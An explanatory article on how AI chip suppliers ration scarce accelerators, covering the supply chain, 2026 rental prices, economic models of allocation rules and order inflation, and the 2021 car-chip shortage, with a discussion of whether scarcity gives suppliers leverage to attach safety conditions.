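# How Scarce AI Chips Are Rationed Among Customers, and Whether Rationing Could Serve Safety

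## What AI chips are, and who decides where they go

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Training and running a neural network both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made for video games. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. The industry calls the capacity these chips provide "compute", whether a company owns the chips or rents them.

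For much of the time since late 2022, AI companies have wanted more compute than suppliers could deliver. An allocation is a supplier's decision about how much each customer gets. Rationing is allocation by any rule other than letting the price rise until demand equals supply. A fairly small number of companies and governments ration AI chips, and in principle they could consider how safely a customer develops AI.

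### From wafer to user

Nvidia designs the processors for its accelerators but owns no chip factories, so it orders them from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for nearly all leading accelerators. It makes a few dozen large processors at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and measures its capacity in wafers per month. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and others want space on the same advanced production lines, and TSMC decides how many wafers each gets.

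The processor also needs memory that can supply it with data fast enough. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of memory chips stacked vertically right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They decide how to divide their factory space between HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and computers, and which chip designers receive the HBM.

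A step called advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work too, with a process called CoWoS, so it also chooses who gets packaging capacity. The scarcest input limits output. If there are enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 90,000 and memory for 80,000, only 80,000 can be made, and extra wafers won't help a designer until it also gets more memory.

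The finished accelerators go back to the chip designer, which decides who gets them, how many and when. Buyers follow this decision most closely. Many of the chips then go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into machines with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Server makers also choose among customers, and the amount of stock they hold can greatly affect how long customers wait. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at one Nvidia partner said that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for systems when Supermicro could ship certain models in about two, because Supermicro had bought stock in advance at its own risk.

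Most AI developers rent servers from cloud providers instead of owning them. These providers are either hyperscalers, very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. A cloud provider decides which outside customers to serve, on what terms, and how much computing capacity to keep for its own products. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic then divide their compute between training new models and answering users.

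One company can hold more than one of these roles. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, competes with Anthropic by developing the Grok models, and also owns large data centres. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble connecting one of these, Colossus 1, to the others, and rented the whole facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Governments are not part of the chain, but they can intervene at any stage through export licences or orders that put some buyers ahead of others.

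New supply takes years because each part of the supply chain is slow to expand. A foundry that wants more capacity has to build a plant, equip it with machines that in some cases only one company makes, and then adjust the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work. As a rule of thumb, this takes three years from decision to full production. Memory plants take about as long. Even in an existing plant, a wafer spends months going through hundreds of steps before packaging, testing and server assembly. Demand may also fall before a new plant opens, so suppliers like to have purchase commitments, which are binding promises to buy future output, before they build.

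### Shortage and high price

Economists say there is a shortage when buyers want more than sellers supply *at the price charged*, which is narrower than the everyday sense of something being expensive and hard to find. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 chips and charges $30,000 each. If buyers want 1,500 at that price, there is a shortage of 500, and the supplier has to choose which buyers get chips. If the supplier raises the price to $45,000 and buyers then want exactly 1,000, the shortage is gone even though the chips cost more, because everyone willing to pay the new price can buy them.

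A rising price is weak evidence of a shortage. Better evidence is a queue, a refused order, a delivery date many months away, or a seller who can insist on terms that buyers would normally reject. AI chip suppliers have to ration because they often keep prices below the level that would end the queue, partly to protect relationships with customers they will need later.

The rental market of early 2026 had both features. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that also helps AI labs find capacity to rent, compares finding compute to booking seats on the last flight out, with high prices and almost nothing available. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) put hourly rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 that spring, up 48% from $2.75 two months before. CoreWeave had meanwhile raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. The longer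 minimum is stronger evidence of scarcity than the price increase, since a seller with idle machines would be unlikely to demand it.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what buyers would actually take, and outsiders can see only what buyers ask for. A customer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to order more than it needs, which is known as order inflation. Stated demand therefore probably exceeds real demand during shortages, when people most want to measure it.

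### How the scarce part has moved

The chain has been short of something for much of the past six years, but not of the same thing.

- 2021: Makers of cars, consoles and appliances could not get enough ordinary chips, many of them cheap controllers from older production lines. Foundry capacity was the scarce part, and AI had little to do with it.
- Late 2022 to 2023: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. Packaging and HBM held back output more than wafers did. H100 rents began at around $4.70 an hour and climbed above $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*.
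- 2024 to 2025: Deliveries caught up and rents fell. The market researcher TrendForce, drawing on the *Financial Times*, described one Nvidia chip that rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later in the year. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged, and smaller providers did the cutting.
- 2026: Demand for rented compute outran supply again, and memory became the tightest input. The memory shortage had been building for more than a year by September 2026.

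Delivery delays contributed a lot to the fall in rents after 2023. While rents were high, a company that bought H100s and rented them out at $4.70 an hour or more could recover its money in under a year and a half, and investors put in still larger sums. Latent Space points out that physical goods arrive late, particularly after repeated shipping delays. Much of the capacity ordered at the peak therefore reached the market after rents had started to fall.

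### The market in December 2026

Nvidia gave the clearest statement of a shortage that year on its results call in late August 2026. Quarterly revenue had risen 106% from a year earlier, to $96.2 billion. The finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast growth of about 70% for the following year. She said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, and that limited supply explained the difference. Martin puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current fiscal year, so 70% growth gives roughly $700 billion and a doubling gives $822 billion, a gap of about $120 billion.

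Kress said memory was the biggest constraint and that its price, already extreme, would keep rising into 2027. Nvidia's resellers described lead times of up to a year. One director at a large reseller did not know how to tell a corporate client that equipment might take eight to 12 months to arrive.

Rents were consistent with this for most of the year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, compares them with the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers. GPU rents rose in 2026, while token prices fell because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use of AI surged, but growth in spending on it slowed sharply. That combination is hard on anyone who rents chips to sell AI, and is one reason to doubt that buyers could have kept paying more.

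In late November, by contrast, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese newswire story relaying the findings, reports that rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, said he had just signed three-to-five-year leases on B200 and B300 chips at 20% below October's average.

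SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that SpaceX had also cut its rents, lowering the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), from a news feed on a Chinese investors' forum, explains that small customers used to pay more than Anthropic or Google for the same chip, and the extra was in effect a charge for scarcity. That charge has almost gone, because the new price roughly equals the bulk price. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour.

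Musk confirmed the cut but disputed how people interpreted it. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper, but that some tightly connected clusters, the kind developers use to train large models, are getting more expensive, and that the average price is rising. SpaceX rents out the GPUs, so Musk has an interest in that interpretation. But it is plausible, because thousands of chips on one fast network are much harder to assemble than the same number in scattered lots.

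Rental figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. An advertised price is what a provider lists, a transacted price is what customers paid in completed rentals, and an implied price is an estimate inferred from other market data. For the H100 in mid-October, the advertised median was $3.53 an hour and the transacted index was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap is not a clean measure of discounting. The table sets them beside transacted prices from the index provider Ornn and the late-November estimates in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell.

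| Chip | Date (2026) | Kind of price | $ per GPU-hour | Recent change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12–18 October | Advertised, median | 3.53 | – | EconoTimes |
| H100 | 16 October | Transacted | 2.74 | Up 4.6% in 30 days | EconoTimes |
| H200 | 23 November | Transacted | 6.53 | Down 16% from 11 November | SpaceX资讯 |
| B200 | 24 November | Transacted | 9.07 | Down 8.8% from 8 November | SpaceX资讯 |
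| B300 | Late November | Transacted | 10.87 | Down 24% from mid-October | SpaceX资讯 |
| H100 | 28 November | Implied | 2.95 | Up 2.1% in a week | EconoTimes |
| H200 | 28 November | Implied | 6.88 | Up 14.7% in a week | EconoTimes |
| B200 | 28 November | Implied | 9.52 | Up 4.7% in a week | EconoTimes |
| B300 | 28 November | Implied | 10.85 | Down 5.7% in a week | EconoTimes |

Hourly prices had fallen from their autumn highs, but some were rising again by the end of the month, and a B200 still rented for more than twice what Blackwell chips had in the spring. The steep drop was in multi-year contracts, where the rent depends on what both sides expect compute to be worth in 2028 or 2029.

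Even in calm periods, customers pay a large premium for short contracts. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated what data-centre companies earn each year per megawatt of capacity: about $40 million on CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on recent three-year deals at the neocloud IREN, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year deals.

财联社 gives two causes for the November fall, and neither involves the industry making more chips. The first is a new US export-control order that left a short-term surplus in the American market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links this to curbs on Chinese companies, which had been renting Nvidia chips remotely in data centres across Southeast Asia; capacity they can no longer use may become available to American labs. A government's rationing decision may therefore have produced part of the glut. The second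 cause is that more expensive financing and delays in building data centres have reduced AI companies' demand for chips. Servers go unsold when buyers have no powered building to put them in, even if those buyers are short of compute.

Both sets of signs could therefore be accurate. Nvidia can be short of memory and unable to fill its orders at the prices it charges while small clusters sit unrented further down the supply chain. But Nvidia's estimate dates from August, before rents began to fall, and it relies on customers' own forecasts. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had committed to rent. If larger customers had over-ordered in the same way, the real gap was smaller than $100 billion.

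## Why suppliers ration instead of raising prices, and what allocation rules do

A higher price would end a shortage and earn the supplier more on every unit, yet many suppliers keep the price unchanged and let customers wait. In the 1990s, General Motors made a gross profit of about $9,000 on each GMC Suburban, which had a sticker price of around $38,000. It could not build enough of them even after expanding capacity several times, and buyers often waited months. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, use the Suburban as an example and note that car manufacturers frequently keep their wholesale prices constant however scarce the cars are.

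### Reasons to hold the price

The economist Arthur Okun argued in 1981 that sellers normally ration instead of raising prices when they set their own prices and the same buyers keep coming back. Buyers accept an increase when the seller's costs have gone up, but they resent one that only reflects how badly they want the product, and start looking for another supplier. This matters a lot with AI chips because some of the biggest customers can switch to chips they design themselves.

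Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) measured that resentment in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. They telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, described a business decision and asked how fair it was. When a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82% called it unfair. When a car dealer with a two-month waiting list added $200 to the list price, 71% did, but only 42% objected when the dealer instead ended a $200 discount. When a shop auctioned its last Cabbage Patch doll before Christmas, 74% thought it unfair, but only 21% did if the money went to UNICEF, so people minded the shop's gain much more than the auction.

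Kahneman and colleagues concluded that buyers feel entitled to the price they are used to and think the seller is entitled to its usual profit. A seller may therefore pass on higher costs but may not profit from the shortage itself. For example, 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to charge more for lettuce after the wholesale price rose. If the same attitudes hold in the chip market, a designer can raise prices to cover more expensive memory and cause little ill will, but raising them because demand has doubled is riskier.

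The respondents were members of the public answering questions about shops and landlords, and a company's purchasing department may care less about fairness. Some evidence suggests that large firms still worry about seeming unfair. When the American West Coast ran short of petrol in 1920, the dominant supplier, Standard Oil of California, rationed its customers and held its price, although it faced neither price controls nor the threat of them. Two economic historians who read its confidential documents concluded that its officers wanted to appear fair. A firm that does fear regulation has another reason not to raise prices, since public anger about them can lead to legislation.

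Goods that people can easily resell are an exception. Hardly anyone objects to selling a house or a painting to the highest bidder, because the buyer ends up with an asset worth what it cost. An accelerator is more like a house than a snow shovel, since its owner can rent it out at the going rate. Concern about fairness alone is therefore a weak explanation for low chip prices.

Buyers' need to invest in advance fits the chip market better. A company that wants to run accelerators has to spend money on a building, a power connection and engineers who know the software, and it can't recover that money if the chips never come. Gilbert and Klemperer (2000), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing*, show that a seller whose customers must make such investments may earn more by committing to a price that leaves some of them without supply.

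Suppose a company must spend $5 million preparing a site, and in a boom the chips to fill it would be worth $30 million to it. If the price rises until demand equals supply, it may climb to $30 million in a boom. The company would then gain nothing from the chips, so it never prepares the site. Now suppose the seller promises to charge $20 million and to ration, and the company expects an even chance of getting chips. Its expected gain is half of $10 million, which just covers the site. The seller earns less per sale in the boom but has more customers ready to buy. Rationing does waste some of the chips' value, because they sometimes go to buyers who value them less than others who miss out.

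Competition is another reason suppliers ration instead of raising prices. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, notes that rivals selling similar products often respond to a price change, so suppliers are reluctant to change wholesale prices and rely mainly on allocation when demand surges.

### When rationing serves need better than price

Supporters of letting the price rise usually argue that scarce goods then go to the people who want them most, while critics usually reply that they go to the people with the most money. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity…*, worked out when each side is right.

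He compared a market price with an equal ration for everyone. He measured a person's need by how much more or less they would buy than other people with the same income. His ideal distribution gave everyone the average share, adjusted up or down by their need. He scored each system by its average squared distance from that ideal.

An equal ration ignores need completely, so its error is the variance of need, written V(ε). A market price responds to need exactly as it should but also lets income in, which produces an error of B²p²V(λ). Here p is the price at which demand equals supply, B is how strongly purchases respond to price, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to a given buyer, which is more for a poor buyer than a rich one. The advantage of the price system is the difference:

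δ = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

If need and income are unrelated, the variance in what people buy at the market price is the sum of the same two terms. So the price does better than equal rations if differences in need explain more than half of the variation in purchases, and worse if they explain less. Other things being equal, a higher market price strengthens the case for rations, because budgets matter more when the good is expensive.

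For AI chips, the formula gives reasons both for rationing and for letting prices rise. Large differences in budgets favor rationing, because a university laboratory and a company with billions from investors may have equally good uses for a cluster, but only the company can pay a boom price for it. Large differences in needs favor prices, because a start-up with a thousand users should not get as many chips as a company serving hundreds of millions. Weitzman assumed that whoever allocates the good cannot tell the buyers apart, so his result applies best within a group of similar customers, such as university laboratories, and poorly to the whole market.

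Weitzman acknowledged the model's limits. It takes supply as fixed, although a high price may lead to more factories. It leaves out who receives the extra revenue, which he thought might be the most important question. It also treats the distribution of one good as important in itself, which economists normally refuse to do. He had medical care and legal aid in mind, and a company buying chips to sell more advertising has a much weaker claim to that kind of treatment.

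Some allocation systems fall between an open auction and an equal ration. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, studied contracts that rank customers, so that the supplier serves the highest-ranked first in a shortage. He found that such contracts can achieve most of the efficiency of a spot market, where the price changes from moment to moment. Spot markets are expensive to organise in some industries. Ranking is common in capital-intensive industries whose output nobody can store. Rented compute is such an industry, since an idle GPU hour cannot be recovered.

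### The rules, with one example

A supplier that has decided to ration still has to choose how. The common rules are:

- Highest bidder: the price rises until the remaining orders add up to the supply. This is the market solution, and the other rules are alternatives to it.
- First come, first served: the supplier fills orders in sequence until it runs out.
- Proportional: every customer gets the same fraction of its order.
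- Linear: the supplier takes the same number of units off every order, and a customer whose order is smaller than the deduction gets nothing.
- Uniform: the supplier sets one cap for everybody, and each customer gets either its order or the cap, whichever is smaller.
- Past purchases: the supplier divides its capacity according to what each customer bought before.

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and three customers who need 150 in total. A needs 80, B needs 50 and C needs 20. If all three order what they need, the proportional rule gives each of them two-thirds of its order. The linear rule cuts each order by 16.7 units. The uniform rule caps each customer at 40 units, so A and B get 40 each and C gets its full 20, for a total of 100.

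Now suppose that A, expecting a cut, orders 160. The table shows what each customer receives in either case. The results for the past-purchases rule are based on purchases last year of 60 units by A, 50 by B and 10 by C. The results for first come, first served are based on A ordering first and B second.

| Rule | Honest orders: A / B / C | A orders 160: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 53.3 / 33.3 / 13.3 | 69.6 / 21.7 / 8.7 |
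| Linear | 63.3 / 33.3 / 3.3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Uniform | 40 / 40 / 20 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
| First come, first served | 80 / 20 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Past purchases | 50 / 41.7 / 8.3 | 50 / 41.7 / 8.3 |

Under the proportional rule, A gains 16 units at the expense of B and C by doubling its order to 160. It could get all 80 units it needs by ordering 280. The linear rule is easier to exploit. Ordering 160 would get A more than it can use, and ordering 110 would get it exactly 80, leaving 20 for B and none for C.

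Under the uniform rule, A can't gain by changing its order. Its order is already above the cap of 40, so a larger one would get it no more units, and one below 40 would get it fewer. B is in the same position, and C already gets everything it wants.

Under the uniform rule, though, A gets half of what it needs while C gets all of it, and a supplier that earns most of its revenue from a few large customers won't like that. A can also get round the cap by ordering through two companies that each ask for 40. The supplier then sees four customers, the cap drops to 26.7, and A's two companies together get 53.3. The rule therefore works only if the supplier knows who is behind each order, which requires know-your-customer checks on who a customer is and what it will do with the product.

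Under a first-come, first-served rule, customers have no reason to order more than they need but a strong reason to order early. They place orders before they know what they will need, so the supplier again learns little from the order book.

### Why buyers order more than they need

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the standard account of order inflation. In its model, several identical retailers order from one manufacturer. No retailer knows exactly how much it will sell, and nobody knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If production falls short of total orders, the manufacturer divides it among the retailers in proportion to their orders.

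If supply were unlimited, each retailer would weigh the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock. If being one unit short costs p and having one left over costs h, the best order covers demand with probability p/(p + h). A retailer that loses $9 on each missed sale and $1 on each leftover unit would order enough to meet demand nine times out of ten.

The possibility of rationing can only push this calculation toward a larger order. If production is sufficient, ordering slightly more than the ideal quantity costs the retailer almost nothing, because near that quantity the two costs nearly cancel out. If production falls short, the retailer receives less than it ordered, and a slightly larger order would have brought it closer to the quantity it wants. Every retailer reasons this way, so in equilibrium they all order more than they would if supply were certain, even if none of them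 is greedy or panicked.

In the example, if A, B and C all double their orders, to 160, 100 and 40, the proportional rule gives them the same amounts as if they had ordered honestly. But the supplier receives orders for 300 units instead of 150, so the shortfall appears to be 200 units when it is really 50. A supplier that builds enough capacity for 300 units will have twice what it needs. Lee and colleagues warn that order data in such a period can have negative value to a manufacturer planning its capacity.

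The distortion grows as it moves up a supply chain. Retailers who fear a shortage at the wholesaler inflate their orders, and wholesalers who fear a shortage at the manufacturer inflate theirs. AI chips pass through at least as many companies, and each buyer between the developer and the foundry may pad an order that already includes someone else's padding. Buyers also inflate orders only when demand is rising, which is when suppliers make their investment decisions.

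Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that under the proportional and linear rules there may be no stable outcome. In those cases a buyer can justify any order above what it wants, however large. In the example, A, B and C can't all get their full needs out of 100 units, so whoever is short has a reason to order more, which leaves someone else short. Lee and colleagues' retailers stop at a finite number because production might turn out to be high, and they would then receive everything they had ordered. That risk is the main thing that limits order inflation, and it disappears if buyers can cancel for free. Under the uniform rule, Lariviere and Cachon found a single stable outcome, in which everyone orders what it wants.

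In *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022) had volunteers in Dutch university laboratories play retailers under the proportional, linear and uniform rules. According to a summary by Gürbüz, players ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10% of the time under the other two. Many exaggerated even when honesty was their best strategy, and those who inflated their orders earned lower profits on average. Players inflated more as the game went on, and they reacted most to the gap between what they ordered and what they received in the latest round. That suggests a customer who gets a deep cut this quarter will ask for more next quarter, whatever it needs.

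The uniform rule also assumes that buyers don't compete with each other, which fits AI companies badly. Liu dropped this assumption and found that buyers may over-order even under equal caps. Suppose two firms sell the same kind of product, and chips cost 20 each. The larger firm can sell at a price of 100 minus the total quantity both sell, and the smaller, whose product is less popular, at 80 minus that total. With unlimited supply, they would buy 33.3 and 13.3 chips, so a supplier with 50 chips could fill both orders. But if the smaller firm orders 25, total orders exceed 50, the cap applies and each firm gets 25. The smaller firm's profit rises from 178 to 250, and the larger firm's falls from 1,111 to 750. An AI company might likewise want chips partly so that a rival can't have them, and equal caps would not stop it.

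Switching to a rule that gets honest orders from buyers can lower the supplier's profits, and sometimes the buyers' too. Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) compares such rules with ones that buyers can manipulate, and proves that no honest rule maximises the buyers' total profits. The example suggests why. The uniform rule keeps A honest by ignoring whatever A requests beyond 40, so A can't get more even when it would make the best use of the chips. A rule that invites inflated orders may also lead the supplier to build more capacity, since it can be surer of selling the output.

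A supplier can also keep its allocation rule but make it expensive to exaggerate orders. Lee and colleagues describe a type of contract common in the computer industry in the 1990s. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the figure by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, and the final figure is binding. A purchase commitment for AI chips works in the same way, since a buyer that has to pay for everything it orders is less likely to order twice what it needs. It will still exaggerate if it expects to rent out the surplus at a profit, as chip buyers could for most of 2026. Suppliers can also publish their production and stock figures, which reassures customers when they wrongly fear a shortage but doesn't relieve a real one.

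### Allocation by past purchases

If orders are unreliable, a supplier can allocate according to what customers bought before. Lee and colleagues recommend this and cite General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard as companies that did it. Car makers call it "turn-and-earn", where a dealer earns the right to another car by selling one. As the table shows, customers gain nothing by inflating this year's order, because the supplier doesn't use it.

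Cachon and Lariviere found that turn-and-earn shifts the exaggeration to an earlier date. In their model, two dealers in separate places, such as Florida and Texas, buy from one manufacturer. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. If it is high, the manufacturer reserves capacity equal to the difference in the dealers' first-period sales for the one that sold more, and the two split the rest equally. For example, if 100 cars are available and the dealers sold 40 and 30 in the first period, they get 55 and 45.

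Each dealer therefore sells more in the slow period than it would otherwise choose to, at a lower margin, to protect its position. In the model, if there is spare capacity in the slow period, each dealer's extra sales equal a quarter of the total shortfall in a boom, multiplied by the probability of the boom. For example, if there is an even chance that the two dealers will be 40 cars short between them next year, each takes five extra cars this year. Since both do it, neither gets ahead. The manufacturer gains because it sells more in its worst period, and the dealers lose. The supply chain as a whole benefits when capacity is slightly tight, but when capacity is very tight, the dealers lose more than the manufacturer gains.

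The rule would suit a chip designer worried about a slump, because customers would have a reason to keep buying through it. But it is bad for newcomers, such as C in the table, which needs 20 units and gets 8.3 because it was small last year. Some car dealers complained that allocation favoured established dealerships over new ones, and manufacturers often made exceptions for new dealers and for those that had lost sales to floods or blizzards. An AI company that has grown tenfold in a year would need a similar exception.

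Suppliers can also reward behaviour other than past sales. Porsche threatened to withhold cars from dealers that sold its new Boxster above the list price. The dealers' only incentive to obey was getting more Boxsters, and the threat was credible because Porsche could sell any car it withheld to someone else. A safety condition, meaning a requirement about how the customer develops or uses AI, would depend on the same kind of pressure.

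### What a place in the queue is worth

A supplier can apply more pressure when the customer would lose more by walking away. Kahneman and colleagues describe a firm's market power as the advantage of its offer over the buyer's second-best alternative. A blizzard makes the chance to buy a snow shovel at $15 much more valuable, though the shovel itself is unchanged.

For chips, this advantage is the scarcity rent, and it takes only a subtraction to find. Say a customer wants q chips that are worth V to it in total. The supplier charges a list price p for each. The customer could get the same compute elsewhere at a price m, but later, and the delay would cost it d. If it buys from the supplier, it is left with V − qp. If it goes elsewhere, it is left with V − qm − d. The difference is:

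scarcity rent = q × (m − p) + d

If a customer buys 10,000 chips at a list price of $30,000 each, when the same compute costs $36,000 elsewhere and a three-month delay would cost it $20 million, the rent is $80 million. Of this, $60 million comes from the lower price and $20 million from avoiding the delay. The customer will accept a condition that costs it $50 million, because it is $30 million better off than if it bought elsewhere. It will refuse one that costs $100 million and buy elsewhere. The rent is the most that any condition can cost the customer before the supplier loses the sale. If the chips are worth less to the customer than the price elsewhere, the limit is lower, because the customer's alternative is to go without, and it will give up no more than V − qp.

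When the two prices meet and the delay is gone, the rent is zero and the customer will accept only conditions that don't burden it. The price gap can close quickly, as it did when SpaceX cut its rental prices for small customers to roughly the bulk price. A company renting 1,000 Blackwell GPUs in bulk at $11 per GPU-hour had been saving about $4 per GPU-hour compared with the small-customer price, or about $35 million a year. After the cut, it saved almost nothing.

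If a supplier sells 1,000 chips at $30,000 each when they would fetch $45,000, it gives up $15 million, which its customers gain as rent. Meeting the supplier's conditions uses up some of that gain, so each dollar the supplier adds to the price of a chip reduces by a dollar the burden it can impose through conditions. A supplier that sells to the highest bidder has no rent to offer customers in exchange for accepting conditions.

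Customers will also spend money to win the rent, by inflating orders, buying through affiliates or courting the supplier's sales staff. Some will buy chips at the list price just to resell them for more, the behaviour Porsche was trying to stop.

The allocation rule determines how the rent is divided, and so which customers the supplier can influence. In the three-customer example, with a gap of $6,000 per chip and no delay, C's rent is $120,000 under the uniform rule, $80,000 under the proportional rule and $20,000 under the linear rule. Many conditions, such as an outside audit, cost about the same for a small customer as for a large one. A would find a $100,000 audit worth accepting under all three rules, but C would find it worth accepting only under the uniform rule.

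## The 2021 chip shortage

In 2021 carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America repeatedly stopped production because they could not get enough chips. The shortage had little to do with AI, but it is relevant to AI chips because suppliers had to choose among customers while several governments publicly pressed them to put carmakers first.

### How carmakers lost their place

The car market had been weak since 2018, and the pandemic weakened it further in early 2020, so carmakers' suppliers cut their chip orders. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that these customers were still reducing their demand in the third quarter and that it recovered suddenly in the fourth.

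By then other customers had filled the production lines. People working from home were buying laptops, tablets and phones, and the makers of those devices wanted all the chips they could get. Taiwan's chipmakers later told their government that they had warned carmakers in early 2020 about the risk of cutting orders while demand from electronics was growing strongly, according to TimesLIVE's *Taiwan says chipmakers to prioritise auto chips amid global shortage* (2021).

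The trade dispute between the United States and China filled chipmakers' production lines further. American sanctions had crippled the phone business of Huawei, a Chinese company, and its rivals ordered more chips to win its customers. Bloomberg (2021) reported that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told reporters that other companies had doubled their orders to secure stock.

When carmakers came back, they had to wait for new production slots, then at least six months for the chips to pass through the supply chain from the foundry to a finished car. Mark Liu said TSMC first heard of the shortage in December 2020 and began squeezing out extra car chips the next month, according to TechCentral. So even a perfect response in January could have done little for car production before the summer. Snowstorms in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip plant then cut supply further, according to Elektroniknet's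 *TSMC*.

### Why carmakers ranked low

Carmakers were small customers. Chips for cars brought in 3% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2020, and chips for smartphones 51%.

Carmakers also mostly needed chips made with older technology, often more than a decade old, for parts such as sensors and power controllers. TSMC planned to spend $25 billion to $28 billion on equipment and plants in 2021, with about 80% going to its most advanced lines and only about 10% to the specialised versions of older technology that cars tend to use.

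Most carmakers had no direct relationship with a foundry either. A carmaker typically buys a braking or engine unit from a parts supplier, which buys the chip inside it from a chip company, which may have ordered it from TSMC. Mark Liu told TIME that when car companies blamed TSMC, he replied, "You are my customer's customer's customer." Forecasts of car demand therefore reached TSMC through at least two other companies.

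Finally, carmakers and their suppliers kept very little stock. Car companies order most parts to arrive shortly before they need them, which saves money as long as deliveries are reliable. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Taiwan's economy ministry also blamed the leading car-chip companies for running down their inventories in the low season. A car plant with a few days' supply of chips has to close if a delivery is delayed, while a phone maker with two months' supply can wait.

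### How suppliers chose among customers

Foundries said little about their allocation rules. When asked how TSMC divided capacity, Wei said in the *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that it was "everybody's foundry" and supported all customers "openly and fairly". Still, public statements show that suppliers combined several practices.

Chipmakers began by honoring orders already in production, which is close to first come, first served. Allocation by past purchases would have treated carmakers no better, since TSMC's revenue from car chips fell 7% in 2020 while its revenue from smartphone chips rose 23%. Under either rule, a customer that cut its orders in a bad year had a weaker claim to chips the next year.

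Suppliers then favoured customers willing to commit for years. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, told investors in 2021 that its long-term supply agreements would bring in more than $19.5 billion over their lifetime, according to Renaissance Capital. That was nearly four times its revenue over the previous 12 months, which was $5.2 billion. UMC, TSMC's smaller Taiwanese rival, took deposits from customers to reserve capacity in a plant extension it had yet to equip.

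Microchip Technology is an American company that makes microcontrollers, the small chips that run a single device such as a window motor. In a February 2021 letter, it offered priority to customers that placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel or postpone (Microchip Technology, 2021). The priority covered only the second six months, and the company did not guarantee supply. Places were first come, first served, and the company expected them to run out within the month. In Microchip Technology's results for early 2021, its chief executive, Ganesh Moorthy, said he could not recall a more acute imbalance between supply and demand in 40 years.

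Prices also rose, but by far less than was needed to end the queue. UMC and another Taiwanese foundry, PSMC, planned to charge 10% to 20% more for rush orders from April 2021, according to DIGITIMES's *Highlights of the day*. TSMC described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Wei said it was "firming up" wafer prices because of rising costs for materials, new plants and more complex production. Buyers tend to accept price increases that reflect higher costs. TSMC's gross margin, which was 53.1% for 2020 and 50% in the second quarter of 2021, is consistent with restraint, although the exchange rate and the cost of starting up new lines explain part of the drop.

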